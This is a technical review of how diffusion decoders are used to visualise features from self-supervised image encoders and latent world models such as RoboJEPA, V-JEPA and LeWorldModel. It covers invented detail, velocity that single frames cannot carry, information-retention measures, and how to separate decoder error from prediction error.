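A distribution with a single peak can still be wide. For example, the block might be anywhere within a 2-centimetre range, with the middle most likely. For a bell-shaped distribution, an ideal two-step decoder reproduces at most half of the true standard deviation, whatever the noise level at the second step. If a token value has a true standard deviation of 0.1 and the second step is at a = 0.5, its standard deviation across the decoded videos is only about 0.01. So even in the case that Zholus and colleagues describe, two-step videos would look more alike than the features justify.

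Blur isn't a reliable sign of the averaging either, because the decoder averages tokens, not pixels. The tokenizer may turn an average of two tokens into a sharp picture that matches neither original.

These calculations show that the success of two steps can't rule out a lot of hidden uncertainty in RoboJEPA's videos, but they assume an ideal network, so they don't establish that the uncertainty is there. Zholus and colleagues offer their explanation as an interpretation and don't measure how much the videos vary.

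To test this, one could take features from a held-out recording and decode them with, say, 100 seeds at each of 2, 10 and 50 steps. For each step count, the standard deviation of every pixel across the seeds would give a map of the variation in each of the 33 frames. If the maps stay close to zero as the number of steps rises, the features probably do determine the video almost completely, at least for this decoder. If the variation grows, two-step decoding understated it.

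The maps need to keep frames and regions separate. Variation would probably be lowest in frames 0, 4, 8 and so on, and highest halfway between them, near the gripper and any object it touches. Averaging over the whole picture could hide this local variation, because a block that fills 1% of the frame can change completely while barely affecting the average. Averaging over the whole clip would mix the encoded frames with the generated ones.

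Motion that varies little between seeds can still be wrong. A decoder that has learned that blocks rarely bounce may leave out the bounce with every seed. Only a comparison with real frames can reveal this kind of error.

### Why one frame doesn't contain velocity

The frames in between would be easier to fill in if the features for frame 4 included each object's speed and direction. V-JEPA 2.1 can process motion. It has one input route for video, which combines patches from two consecutive frames, and another for single images (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2.1*, 2026). A learned marker identifies the route, which Mur-Labadia and colleagues say helps the model separate the static appearance in images from the motion in videos. RoboJEPA sends every frame through the image route, so each grid of features describes one still picture.

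Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, prove that no encoder can recover velocity from such a picture in general. Let q be the positions of everything in the scene. If a renderer g draws a frame from the positions alone, the features are

z = enc(g(q))

Velocity doesn't appear in this formula. A ball rolling left and a ball rolling right through the same point produce identical frames, and therefore identical features, regardless of how large the encoder is or how long it is trained.

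The proof assumes that frames have no motion blur, which is true of most simulators but not of real cameras. Blur can show how fast a ball is moving and along which line, though usually not in which of the two directions. The proof also doesn't apply if position determines velocity, as it does for a train on a one-way track. Position can also hint at velocity without determining it. For example, a cup in mid-air with no gripper around it is probably falling. A decoder can learn such regularities and draw the likely motion, but that motion comes from the decoder's prior.

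Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on the released LeWorldModel networks for four tasks, including Push-T. They trained linear probes on the frozen features and measured R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. R² was between 0.94 and 0.98 for positions and within 0.005 of zero for velocities.

This result agrees with the proof but supports it less than it seems to. Probes given features from two or three consecutive frames also scored about zero for velocity, even though those features contain an object's position at several moments. These probes must have failed for some reason other than the lack of a second frame. For example, the movement between frames may have been too small compared with the error in the encoded positions.

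In another test, Zhang and colleagues started the Push-T simulator twice from the same positions but with opposite velocities. The true futures ended up more than 230 pixels apart after six seconds, while LeWorldModel's predictions separated by less than 1% of the true amount. But the researchers had to change the simulator's damping for objects to glide at all. LeWorldModel was trained on recordings in which objects stop almost immediately, so nothing in its training would have led it to predict gliding.

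Their three purpose-built simulations, of a freely gliding ball, a pendulum, and a pole balanced on a cart, are more informative. Each pair of runs again began with identical frames and opposite velocities. A predictor that received only the current frame gave the same future for both runs, as any deterministic network must when its inputs are identical. A predictor that received three frames separated the two futures by 89% of the true distance for the ball, 112% for the pendulum, and 21% for the cart and pole.

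Zhang and colleagues also trained models with a recurrent predictor, which processes frames one after another, and probed their features for velocity. The correlation between the probe's estimate and the true velocity was between −0.04 and 0.04 for single frames, between 0.72 and 0.91 for pairs, and between 0.83 and 0.96 for three frames. In these simulations, a sequence of features contained velocity information that the features of a single frame lacked.

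However, a sequence provides only the average velocity over each interval. If a block is 4 centimetres further along after 200 milliseconds, it averaged 20 centimetres per second, but it may have moved steadily or received a quick shove and stopped halfway through the interval. The bouncing block's average velocity is zero.

Zhang and colleagues found a related limit with Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm driven by random forces. Using features from three frames, probes could recover the arm's pose but nothing measurable about its velocity. They suggest that the velocity changed too quickly for the interval between frames. When they shortened the interval, the probes failed for both velocity and pose, so the test didn't settle whether they were right.

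The same gap affects the beginning of a rollout. Zholus and colleagues start some of RoboJEPA's rollouts from one frame and others from two. If the only starting frame shows a ball halfway across the table, the predictor has no measurement of the ball's velocity. It can work out how the arm will move because it also receives the robot's pose and planned actions. But it invents any rolling motion from what balls usually did in the training data, before the decoder adds anything. A second frame at least provides the ball's average velocity, so a test of how objects move should begin with two or more frames.

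### Marking and checking the generated frames

The simplest safeguard is to mark every frame that has no features of its own, for instance with a grey border. For RoboJEPA, that means three of every four frames after the first. It also helps to include a second version of the video with only the encoded frames, at five frames a second. If the gripper touches a cup only in the marked frames, the video isn't evidence that the world model predicted the contact.

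The next step is to measure how good the generated frames are, which requires a held-out recording made at 20 frames a second or more. The researcher encodes every fourth frame, decodes the clip, and compares the generated frames in between with the real ones, which the decoder never received. DROID (60 frames a second), AgiBot World (30) and RoboCasa (20) are fast enough. Bridge, RoboSet and Language-Table have only five frames a second in RoboJEPA's training set. This test can't check the motion generated for them from features taken at 5 Hz, because there are no real frames in between.

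Pixel error is a poor score for the comparison because blurry frames can score well. Tracking the position of the gripper or an object gives a clearer measure. The decoder should also do better than a simple baseline, such as moving each object in a straight line between the encoded frames. Moments of contact need a separate score because most of a robot recording shows slow movement, which almost any method can fill in. A good overall average could therefore hide that the decoder gets every bounce and slip wrong.

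If a claim depends on a brief contact, predicting features more often would be better. RoboJEPA's training data covers several frame rates, and each action represents the total movement between two frames, so its predictor might cope with shorter steps. But a rollout of the same duration would then need more predictions, giving errors more chances to accumulate, and the decoder would need retraining for the new spacing.

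## Drawing many pictures from one feature to see what it holds

One picture from a diffusion decoder doesn't show which details came from the features, but comparing several pictures made from the same features can narrow it down. Bordes and colleagues built RCDM in 2021 for this purpose. They encode an image, keep its features fixed, and run the decoder several times with different starting noise. They conclude that the features contain the details that stay the same in all the pictures and lack the ones that vary greatly.

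An ideal diffusion decoder samples from p(x | z), the distribution of pictures x given features z, so whatever the features determine is the same in every sample.

### What RCDM found in image encoders

Bordes and colleagues studied versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The supervised version learned to classify photos from labels, while the self-supervised versions learned, without labels, to give similar features to altered copies of the same photo, such as cropped or recoloured ones. Self-supervised training usually adds a small network, the projector, on top of the main network, the backbone. The training objective applies to the projector's output, but people usually discard the projector after training because the backbone's features work better for other tasks.

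With a separate decoder for each kind of feature, samples from backbone features closely resembled each other, down to an animal's pose and size, while samples from projector features varied much more. Across four models, linear probes also classified photos 8 to 10 percentage points more accurately from backbone features than from projector features. This supports the comparison because a probe doesn't generate an image, so invented detail can't affect its result. But probe accuracy measures only how well the features identify the class, not whether they contain the pose.

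Bordes and colleagues tested whether self-supervised features ignore the alterations used in training, as many researchers had assumed. They altered a photo in one way at a time and decoded the features of each version. The pictures decoded from the backbone features showed changes in scale, in background colour, and from colour to greyscale, but not vertical shifts. The projector features seemed to keep scale but lose background colour and the change to greyscale.

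Pictures drawn from supervised features varied much more in the background and the style of the object than those drawn from self-supervised features. Supervised features were also easier to disturb. When the researchers slightly changed the pixels of a dog photo to fool the classifier, the decoder drew lions from the supervised features. From self-supervised features, it kept drawing dogs until people could see the changes.

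Another comparison used a satellite photo of the Earth and three networks: an untrained one with random weights, a supervised one and a self-supervised one. The background again varied between pictures drawn from the supervised features. The untrained network helps separate the effects of training from those of the network's design. But it isn't a zero-information baseline, because random weights still preserve a lot of information, such as overall brightness. Bordes and colleagues also followed one network during training. After one pass through the data, pictures drawn from a parrot's features showed vehicles in similar colours. After five passes, the shapes were clearer.

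All of these readings depend on the samples matching the features they came from. To check this, Bordes and colleagues encoded each sample and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photos by how close their features were to the sample's. The photo that supplied the original features had a mean rank of 1.00 for two self-supervised encoders, DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR. For the supervised network it was 5.65. The researchers suggest that supervised training gives photos of the same class such similar features that a small error changes which photo is nearest.

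A rank shows whether the original is closer to a sample than other photos are, but not how close it is. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) measured this distance for RCDM with a supervised ResNet-50, using the features of 200 photos. The average squared distance between a sample's features and the target was 277, compared with 71 for the nearest other real photo. The samples looked plausible, but a different photo usually matched the target features better, so the samples are weak evidence about what the network encodes.

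Shirahama and colleagues' own decoder reached 8.6. It steers Stable Diffusion towards the target features at every step, which takes about two and a half hours per image and often gives unrealistic results. It also minimises the distance used as the score, so part of its advantage over RCDM is to be expected. The comparison between RCDM and real photos doesn't have this problem.

### Decoding predictions for hidden regions

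*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) later applied the procedure to the predictor of a new model, I-JEPA, which predicts the features of a hidden block of an image from the rest. To visualise a prediction, the researchers averaged the predicted features over the block and trained an RCDM decoder on the result. The samples shared high-level parts, such as the back of a bird in the right pose, but differed in fine detail and background. The researchers concluded that the predictor "correctly captures positional uncertainty". However, averaging over the block removes some information about position, so it may cause part of the variation in position.

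*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) did the same for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In training, the researchers hid an average of about 90% of each clip, covering the same areas in every frame. The predictor received the features of the visible parts and the positions of the hidden ones, and computed features for the hidden parts. The researchers then froze the encoder and predictor and trained a diffusion decoder on these predictions. The decoder never received the visible parts of the video, so it couldn't fill in the hidden parts by extending them.

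Bardes and colleagues drew several samples for each clip and placed them in the gaps of the original video. They report that the samples fit the visible surroundings in space and time and show various objects at various locations with consistent motion. In some samples, an object stays the same after something partly hides it, which they describe as an understanding of object permanence.

Their best-supported finding is that the decoded region fits its surroundings. If the edge of a road continues across the boundary in every sample, the decoder must have gotten the edge's position from the predicted features, unless roads are nearly always in that place.

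The evidence on motion and permanence is weaker. V-JEPA's predictor computes only one set of features for each hidden region, so all the differences between samples come from the decoder's noise. If one sample shows a dog and another a bicycle, the features don't determine the object, and the decoder supplies one. A decoder trained on video will also tend to make that object move smoothly and reappear after something hides it. Smooth motion within each sample is therefore not evidence about the features, but it would be evidence if the objects in all the samples moved left at the same speed.

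To show that the predictor captures uncertainty *correctly*, one would also have to compare the spread of positions with the places where the object could really have been. Bardes and colleagues offer the pictures as qualitative evidence and don't make this comparison. They also trained their decoder on predictions instead of encoded real frames, so it may have learned to correct the predictor's systematic errors. The samples show what a decoder can recover from the predictions, which may be more than a planner gets from comparing those predictions directly with goal features.

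*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) varies the feature instead of the noise. Its predictor takes a random input, so it can make several different predictions for the same hidden region. The paper decodes five of these with the same starting noise, so any difference between the pictures must come from the predictions. With a deterministic predictor, all five would be identical. Measured by LPIPS, the pictures differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions such as sky or grass.

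Even here, the decoder affects how large the differences look, because a small change in the features might tip it from drawing one object to drawing another. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore also provide a measure that needs no decoder. They compute N = 50 predictions for each image patch p and average the variance over the d numbers in its feature vector:

U_p = (1/d) · Σⱼ Varᵢ[ẑᵢⱼ]

where ẑᵢⱼ is number j in prediction i for that patch. The rank correlation between U_p and the actual prediction error was 0.33 across patches from all images, but only 0.16 on average within a single image. The spread of the predictions is thus a poor guide to where in an image the errors are.

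### Measuring how much the features retain

Words like "constant" and "varies greatly" leave the judgement to the viewer. For an attribute a that we can measure in each picture, such as a cup's colour or position, we can calculate how much of its variation the features retain:

share retained = 1 − E[Var(a | z)] / Var(a)

Var(a | z) is the variance of the attribute a among samples drawn from the same features, and E averages it over the features of many test frames. Var(a) is the variance among all the samples from all the frames. With an ideal decoder, the result equals the R² of the best possible probe for that attribute.

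Suppose half of the frames show a red cup and half a blue one. If we count red as 1 and blue as 0, Var(a) is ½ × ½ = 0.25. There are three cases to compare:

| What the features contain | Samples from one frame | Var(a given z) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact colour | all the same colour | 0 | 1 |
| A strong hint of the colour | 90% one colour, 10% the other | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Nothing about the colour | half red, half blue | 0.25 | 0 |

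With more than two colours, each colour gets its own 0-or-1 variable, and we add up the variances before dividing.

The share depends on the test frames as well as the features. Suppose the block's position has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres across the samples from one frame. If its standard deviation over all frames is 10 centimetres, the share is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. If the frames all show the block in a small area and the overall standard deviation is 2.5 centimetres, the share is only 0.36. The spread in centimetres is therefore worth reporting too.

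A few samples can also match by luck. The main RCDM comparison shows seven samples for each kind of feature, and the test with altered photos shows three. If 20% of all possible samples had a different colour, all seven would still match 21% of the time, and all three would match 51% of the time. It takes 14 samples to bring this below 5%. When the variance is averaged over many frames, even two samples per frame can be enough, if the variance is computed by dividing by n − 1 instead of n.

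### When every training cup is red

If every cup in the decoder's training data is red, the decoder will draw red cups whatever the features contain, so agreement among the samples proves nothing about the features. In this case, both variances in the formula are zero and their ratio is undefined.

It is easy to miss this by taking Var(a) from the real test frames instead of the samples. If half of those frames show blue cups, Var(a) is 0.25 and the formula gives a perfect score of 1, even though the decoder draws every blue cup as red. Comparing each sample with the original frame avoids the error. With an ideal decoder and test frames like its training frames, the sample and the original are two independent draws from p(x | z), so their average squared difference is twice the variance within z:

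share retained = 1 − E[(a_sample − a_true)²] / (2 · Var(a_true))

For the decoder that always draws red, this gives 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0. The zero shows that the pictures don't reflect the original's colour, but the features may still contain it. In the case with a strong hint, the sample and the original disagree 18% of the time, which gives 0.64 as before. If the two formulas give clearly different results, the decoder isn't sampling from p(x | z) on these frames.

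A correlation in the training data can make both formulas misleading. Suppose all the red cups are in one kitchen and all the blue cups are in another. The decoder can then draw the right colour every time from features that identify the kitchen, though the encoder may have discarded the colour of the cup itself. Putting a blue cup in the first kitchen would show whether the features hold the cup's colour or only identify the kitchen.

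Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, faced a similar problem when they used RCDM to test whether encoders memorise their training photos. From a crop that showed only water, they recovered the black swan elsewhere in the photo. They point out that this wouldn't indicate memorisation if black swans were the only water animals in the data. They therefore split ImageNet into three parts, trained one encoder on each of the first two, and trained RCDM on the third. The encoder that wasn't trained on the swan photo shows how much can be guessed about the animal from water alone. For a photo outside the encoder's training set, the decoded pictures suggested some kind of waterbird but not the right one.

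### Samples that vary too little

A decoder can also make features look more informative than they are by drawing nearly the same picture every time. Decoding in very few steps can average away differences, as the two-step calculation for RoboJEPA showed. Distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher", can also reduce variety. A common form penalises the student for outputs the teacher would rarely produce, but not for omitting outputs the teacher would produce.

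Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured this in models that generate images from text. They made ten pictures for each prompt and scored each model as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. For SD3-Medium, the teacher scored 0.269 and its four-step student scored 0.214. Replacing only the student's first step with the teacher's raised the student's score to 0.312.

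That is higher than the teacher's own score, so more variety isn't always more accurate. A feature decoder whose pictures vary too much would make the features seem to hold less information than they do. The effect may be smaller in feature decoders than in Tang and colleagues' models, because a text prompt determines much less of a picture than a grid of features does.

Ordinary quality checks can miss a lack of variety. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) points out that a model can produce realistic images across many prompts while different seeds for the same prompt give nearly the same image. In the cup example, a decoder might draw red and blue cups equally often overall but always use the same colour for a given set of features. If that colour were unrelated to the real cup's, the first formula would give 1 and the comparison with the original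 frames would give 0.

Classifier-free guidance narrows the samples too. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes it as roughly sampling from a sharpened distribution, which for a feature decoder with guidance weight w is proportional to

p(x) · p(z | x)ʷ

Suppose red and blue cups are equally common and the features of each frame give odds of 4 to 1 for the correct colour. Without extra guidance (w = 1), 80% of the samples have the correct colour and the share retained is 0.36. With the same features and w = 3, the odds become 4³ = 64 to 1, so about 98% of the samples have the correct colour and the share retained rises to 0.94.

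The effect also depends on when the guidance is strong. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) found that strong guidance in the early steps removes rarer outcomes, such as unusual layouts, while strong guidance in the late steps makes fine details more alike. Some samplers change the guidance weight from step to step, so the weight has to be 1 at every step, not just on average.

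### Samples that vary too much

Variation between samples doesn't prove that a detail is missing from the features, because the decoder may have failed to use it. Bordes and colleagues used a DINO network trained on ImageNet to encode maps of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, in which each type of object has its own colour. An RCDM decoder trained on ImageNet reconstructed the maps badly, but one trained on Cityscapes maps reproduced them almost exactly from the same encoder's features, so the features did contain the details that the first decoder missed.

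The decoder's design can also cause such failures. RCDM compresses the 2,048 feature values to 512 before using them, so it may lose information that the encoder kept. Even so, *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025), a paper on image search, applies the full rule, including the claim that qualities that vary across samples are not in the representation. Bardes and colleagues use only the safer half when they interpret V-JEPA's samples, that qualities shared across samples are in the representation. A detail that varies shows only that this decoder doesn't recover it. A probe that reads the detail from the same features would show that they contain it.

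Changing the features on purpose also tests the decoder. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) move the features of an image along one direction at a time, keep them within the range found in real data, and decode the result. If a move along a "colour" direction turns a red cup blue and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, the decoder can use colour information.

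The before-and-after pictures also help show what a direction represents. An automatic method had named one direction "tracks", but the pictures showed that it represented a central view down a receding railway track rather than rails wherever they appear in an image.

### Why encoding the samples again can't expose invented detail

It is tempting to verify a decoded picture by passing it back through the encoder and comparing the result with the original features. But every image x′ that an ideal decoder can draw from p(x | z) satisfies

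enc(x′) = z

so the distance is always zero, however much of the picture the decoder invented. If the encoder discards colour, the decoder can draw a blue cup as red and the picture will still pass perfectly. The check fails for invented detail in general because the encoder discards exactly the information that the decoder was free to make up.

RCDM's mean ranks of 1.00 therefore show that the samples match the features, but not that they match the original photos in every detail. The ranks also show that the features are fairly specific, since the original ranked ahead of 49,999 other photos. But picking one photo out of 50,000 takes only about 16 bits of information, while an uncompressed RCDM picture has more than 1.5 million bits, so a sample can pass this test with a largely invented background.

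Encoding the samples again is more useful for finding decoder errors. If the samples show a cup in several places and their features are far from the target feature, the decoder has failed to follow the target feature, so the variation isn't evidence that the target feature omits the cup's position. Discarding samples whose features are too far from the target removes some of these failures.

The acceptable distance between a sample and its target depends on the detail being checked. For colour, one can recolour the cup in real frames and measure how much the features change. If they change by a squared distance of 100 and a typical sample is 10 away from its target, a cup of the wrong colour should stand out. If they change by only 1, the check can't show whether the colour is right, even though the features contain it.

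## Separating the decoder's errors from the world model's

If a decoded prediction shows the block in the wrong place, the predictor may have made the mistake, or the decoder may have drawn good features badly. To help tell the two apart, *LePlanner* uses the same three rows as Assran and colleagues (actual frames, re-encoded frames and decoded predictions), but it also measures how good its decoders are.

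Let x be the actual frame, z its features, ẑ the predicted features for the same moment, and D the decoder. The error in the decoded prediction then splits into two parts:

D(ẑ) − x = [D(ẑ) − D(z)] + [D(z) − x]

The last bracket is the difference between the actual frame and the re-encoded frame. Neither frame involves the predictor, so this difference isn't a prediction error. The other bracket is the difference between the re-encoded frame and the decoded prediction, which *LePlanner* attributes to the world model's predictions.

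Both the encoder and the decoder contribute to the gap between the actual and re-encoded frames. If the encoder discards the block's colour, even a perfect decoder can't restore it, so *LePlanner* goes too far in calling the gap "the decoder's fault and nothing else".

### An accurate decoder and a blurry one

*LePlanner* trained two decoders to decode LeWorldModel's 192 numbers, one for TwoRooms, in which an agent must go through a doorway to reach a target, and one for Push-T. The table compares each decoder's squared pixel error with that of the mean image, the best output for a decoder that ignores the features.

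| Task | Test frames | Decoder's error | Mean image's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | from held-out episodes | 0.000006 | 0.00193 | 324 |
| Push-T | held-out frames, not whole episodes | 0.00068 | 0.00482 | 7.1 |
| Push-T | 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 |

The inverse of the ratio is the share of pixel variation that the decoder fails to reproduce. It is 0.3% for TwoRooms and 27% for Push-T on fresh frames. Push-T's better ratio of 7.1, which corresponds to 14%, probably overstates the decoder's accuracy, because splitting a dataset by frame can put almost identical neighbours from one episode into both the training and test sets.

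In the TwoRooms example, the re-encoded frames match the actual ones throughout. The predicted features are close to the real ones after the first block of five actions, with a latent drift (mean squared difference per feature value) of 0.101, but from the second block on the drift is about 1.85. The decoded prediction shows the agent stuck at the dividing wall, while the real agent has gone through the doorway. Since the decoder is so accurate here, it is reasonable to look for the cause in the prediction.

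LeWorldModel's training gives an approximate scale for these numbers. It pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution, and if each feature value has a variance of 1, the average squared difference between the features of two unrelated frames is 2. On that scale, a drift of 1.85 means that the prediction is barely closer to the real frame than a randomly chosen frame would be. The scale isn't exact because the training may not reach this distribution, especially in a task where so little varies between frames.

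However, the researchers warn that only the first block was complete. The later blocks contained padding, so their drift values aren't directly comparable with the first block's. Some of the jump may come from the padding, and a rollout with five complete blocks would be a better test.

The pictures also don't support *LePlanner*'s explanation that a smooth predictor crosses a wall when it shouldn't. In the example, the predicted agent stops at the wall and the real one gets past it. The three rows can suggest that the prediction failed, but they don't show why. The failure also didn't matter much here, since the real agent finished 15.5 pixels from its target, just inside the tolerance of 16.

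On Push-T, the re-encoded frames are already visibly blurrier than the actual frames, so blur in the decoded predictions is not evidence about the predictor. Maes and colleagues' probes recovered the block's position and angle well from the same kind of features, which suggests much of this blur comes from the decoder. The researchers use these pictures only to judge the block's rough position and angle. The predicted block stays close to the real one while the drift rises steadily from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks.

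The smallest prediction error that decoded pictures can reveal depends on the decoder's own error, measured in the same units. A Push-T attempt succeeds if the block ends up within 20 pixels and 20 degrees of its goal. If the decoder misplaces the block by 5 pixels on real frames, its pictures could show whether a prediction is 40 pixels off, but not whether it is 3 pixels off. The decoder's position error can be found by measuring how far the block moves when real frames are encoded and decoded, but not from a ratio of errors in pixel values.

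### Features the decoder never trained on

The three-row comparison relies on the decoder working as well on predicted features as on real ones. The re-encoded row can't test this because it contains only the kind of features the decoder trained on.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, describe how an error in the features turns into an error in the picture. If the error δ is small, then

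‖D(z + δ) − D(z)‖² ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ²

where δᵢ is the part of the error along direction i in feature space and gᵢ is the decoder's sensitivity to that direction. Suppose a decoder has a sensitivity of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The same drift then changes the picture 100 times as much, in squared error, if it lies along the first direction. But LeWorldModel's planner measures plain distance, which gives every direction equal weight. A large gap between the re-encoded frame and the decoded prediction may therefore come from a small drift, while a large drift may leave the picture almost unchanged.

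Du and colleagues tested the effect of the decoder in image generation. They averaged the features from 23 layers of an image encoder, trained a decoder to rebuild images from these averages, and trained a diffusion model to generate new averages. The decoder rebuilt real images well, but leaving a single early layer out of the average raised its error by up to 3 decibels, which is a doubling of the squared error. The researchers then trained another decoder on averages of random subsets of the layers, and its error rose by less than half a decibel in the same test.

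The standard decoder and the sturdier one each turned the same 50,000 generated features into images. The FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower means more alike), was 3.01 with the standard decoder and 2.21 with the sturdier one. Since the features were identical, the difference came from the decoders. On real features, the sturdier decoder had a slightly lower pixel error but a worse FID, 0.42 against 0.18. A decoder's score on real images is therefore a poor guide to how well it decodes generated features.

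The advantage disappeared when the researchers used guidance, which they say brings the generated features closer to real ones. Both decoders then had an FID of 1.25. The experiment tested image generation, not robot prediction, but the result suggests that the problem grows as features move further from the decoder's training data. In a rollout, that would make the later frames the least reliable.

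The same swap would work for a world model. One could train two decoders that do equally well on real frames, one of them with noise added to its training features, and decode the same predictions with both. Wherever their pictures differ, at least one shows something the predicted features don't determine. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both decoders learned from the same frames and may have the same biases.

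### Averages of several futures

A predictor trained with squared error can produce unusual features because, as Boduljak and colleagues noted, it approximates the average of the possible future features. Suppose a block is equally likely to slide to the left or the right of a post, and the two outcomes have features z_L and z_R. The best prediction under squared error is (z_L + z_R)/2, which may not match the features of any real frame.

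The picture decoded from this average depends on how the decoder works. A decoder that reads the block's position from the features as a single number will draw one sharp block in the middle, inside the post. Another decoder may draw two faint blocks, as a regression decoder does for real features that fit both positions. A diffusion decoder may draw one solid block on one side or the other. The re-encoded row would look perfect in every case, because each real frame shows the block in only one place.

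The predictor averages the features of two possible outcomes, and the decoder determines what that average looks like. If the decoder drew a sharp block inside the post, the picture would wrongly suggest that the model predicts an impossible outcome with high confidence.

Latent drift doesn't reveal the problem either. As with pixel error, predicting the average of the possible outcomes gives half the expected squared error of picking one at random, so the impossible state scores better.

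Measuring the length of predicted feature vectors can help to find averaged predictions. In a Gaussian feature space with 192 dimensions, nearly all real feature vectors have a length close to √192, or about 13.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average of two unrelated vectors has a length of about 9.8, far outside this range. Two futures of the same scene will have much more similar features. If they correlate at 0.8, their average has a length of about 13.1. That difference is hard to notice in one prediction, but over many uncertain predictions it would show up as a consistent shortfall.

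*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict both features and actions. Because squared error pushes an action predictor toward the average action, the model generates actions with a method related to diffusion, but its feature predictor is still trained with squared error. On held-out robot recordings, its decoded rollouts keep the handled object and the robot's coarse motion but lose some fine detail. Averaging by the feature predictor could explain the loss, but so could a decoder that handles predicted features badly, and the pictures don't show which is responsible.

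### Coherent pictures of wrong predictions

A wrong prediction can still look convincing. In one example from *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models*, the picture seems to improve while the prediction gets worse. The researchers stored the weights of a DINO-WM model with 4 bits each instead of 32, which saves memory but adds rounding errors. They gave the model three real frames and a recorded series of actions, let it predict five steps, and drew the results with the original, unrounded decoder.

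In the first predicted frame, the T-shaped block is distorted. By the fifth, its shape is more coherent, but its position and angle are still wrong. The measured errors moved in opposite directions:

| Error | First step | Fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| Features, compared with the unrounded model's predictions | 1.449 | 0.473 |
| Pixels, compared with the recorded frames | 0.00362 | 0.00600 |

The researchers attribute this to the predictor's input, which is the features of the last three frames. At first, these features come from the rounded encoder, which distorts them. From the fourth step on, the predictor receives only its own output, so the encoder's distortions no longer enter directly. The features then look more normal again, but the block is already in the wrong place.

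This is a single sequence, and the two errors are measured against different references. The unrounded model also makes mistakes over five steps, so some of the rise in pixel error may not come from rounding. Still, anyone who judged the rollout by the block's shape would conclude that it recovered, while tracking the block's position and angle would have shown that it did not.

Different features can also lead to nearly the same picture. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the features of 64 photos and then searched for images that matched the noisy features. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, the recovered images still correlated at 0.9 or higher with the originals when the noisy features correlated at only 0.3 with the clean ones. If the noise is independent of the features, a correlation of 0.3 means its variance was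 about ten times theirs.

A decoded prediction that matches the real frame therefore doesn't prove that the drift is small. Onoo and colleagues' result may not carry over fully, because they used a search instead of a trained decoder. They also studied large layers, one with about 800,000 numbers per photo, where random noise can cancel out across many redundant values. LeWorldModel has only 192 numbers, and a predictor's errors aren't random noise.

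Drift that the picture hides can be harmless or harmful, depending on how it affects the planner's choice. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* points out that an error that shifts the cost of every action sequence by the same amount doesn't change their order, but an error that differs between sequences can reverse it. Rounding more parts of another model, PLDM, made its prediction error 4.2 times as large, yet its success rate on Push-T stayed at 67%.

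### Good pictures from a planner that fails

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) used decoded pictures to investigate a planning failure. They kept LeWorldModel frozen and added a high-level predictor. It takes the current features and a 32-number code summarising several steps of actions, and predicts the features after those steps. A planner searches for codes that lead to the goal, and the original LeWorldModel planner then tries to reach the first predicted state, called a subgoal.

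Adding a second level to LeWorldModel was supposed to help with distant goals, but it lowered the success rate. With goals 50 steps away on Push-T, LeWorldModel alone succeeded in 52.7% of attempts and the two-level version in 38.7%. To test whether the features were at fault, Caselli and colleagues trained a decoder and compared its pictures with the real future frames. Pictures decoded from real features had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 36.9 decibels and those from predicted features 33.1, so prediction made the squared error about 2.4 times as large. On SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and has a maximum of 1, the scores were 0.991 and 0.983.

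From these scores, Caselli and colleagues infer that the failures are more likely due to planning, timing or the choice of subgoals than to features that contain no useful information. This claim is modest as worded, and the pictures support it, because a decoder couldn't have drawn the scenes so well from features that contained nothing about them. But the pictures can't rule out milder faults in the features or the predictor, for three reasons.

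The researchers also trained the decoder to turn predicted features into the real future frames, giving this training half as much weight as the training on real features. The decoder could therefore learn to correct the predictor's regular mistakes. A decoder trained only on real features might have scored below 33 decibels.

Another problem is that most of a Push-T frame never changes. In *LePlanner*'s test, the mean image alone scores about 23 decibels. Turning the block by 20 degrees makes an attempt fail but changes only a small part of the picture, so a high average score doesn't guarantee a useful prediction.

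The most important limitation of this test is that its predictions came from recorded actions, which the planner doesn't use. For goals 50 steps away, the planner tries 1,500 codes in each of 40 rounds and keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. A search over 60,000 candidates will tend to find codes whose predicted outcome is closer to the goal than the real outcome would be.

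Caselli and colleagues' other tests suggest that this is what happened. They split the route to the goal into two stages and measured the squared error of the predicted features at the end of each. With codes from recorded actions, the error was 0.081 after the first stage and 0.216 after the second. With codes chosen by the planner, it was 0.347 and then 0.011. The planner had found a predicted route that ended almost exactly at the goal but passed through a very different intermediate state. That difference alone doesn't prove a mistake, since there may be several good routes. But the planner's subgoals decoded into diffuse pictures, with no clear position for the block.

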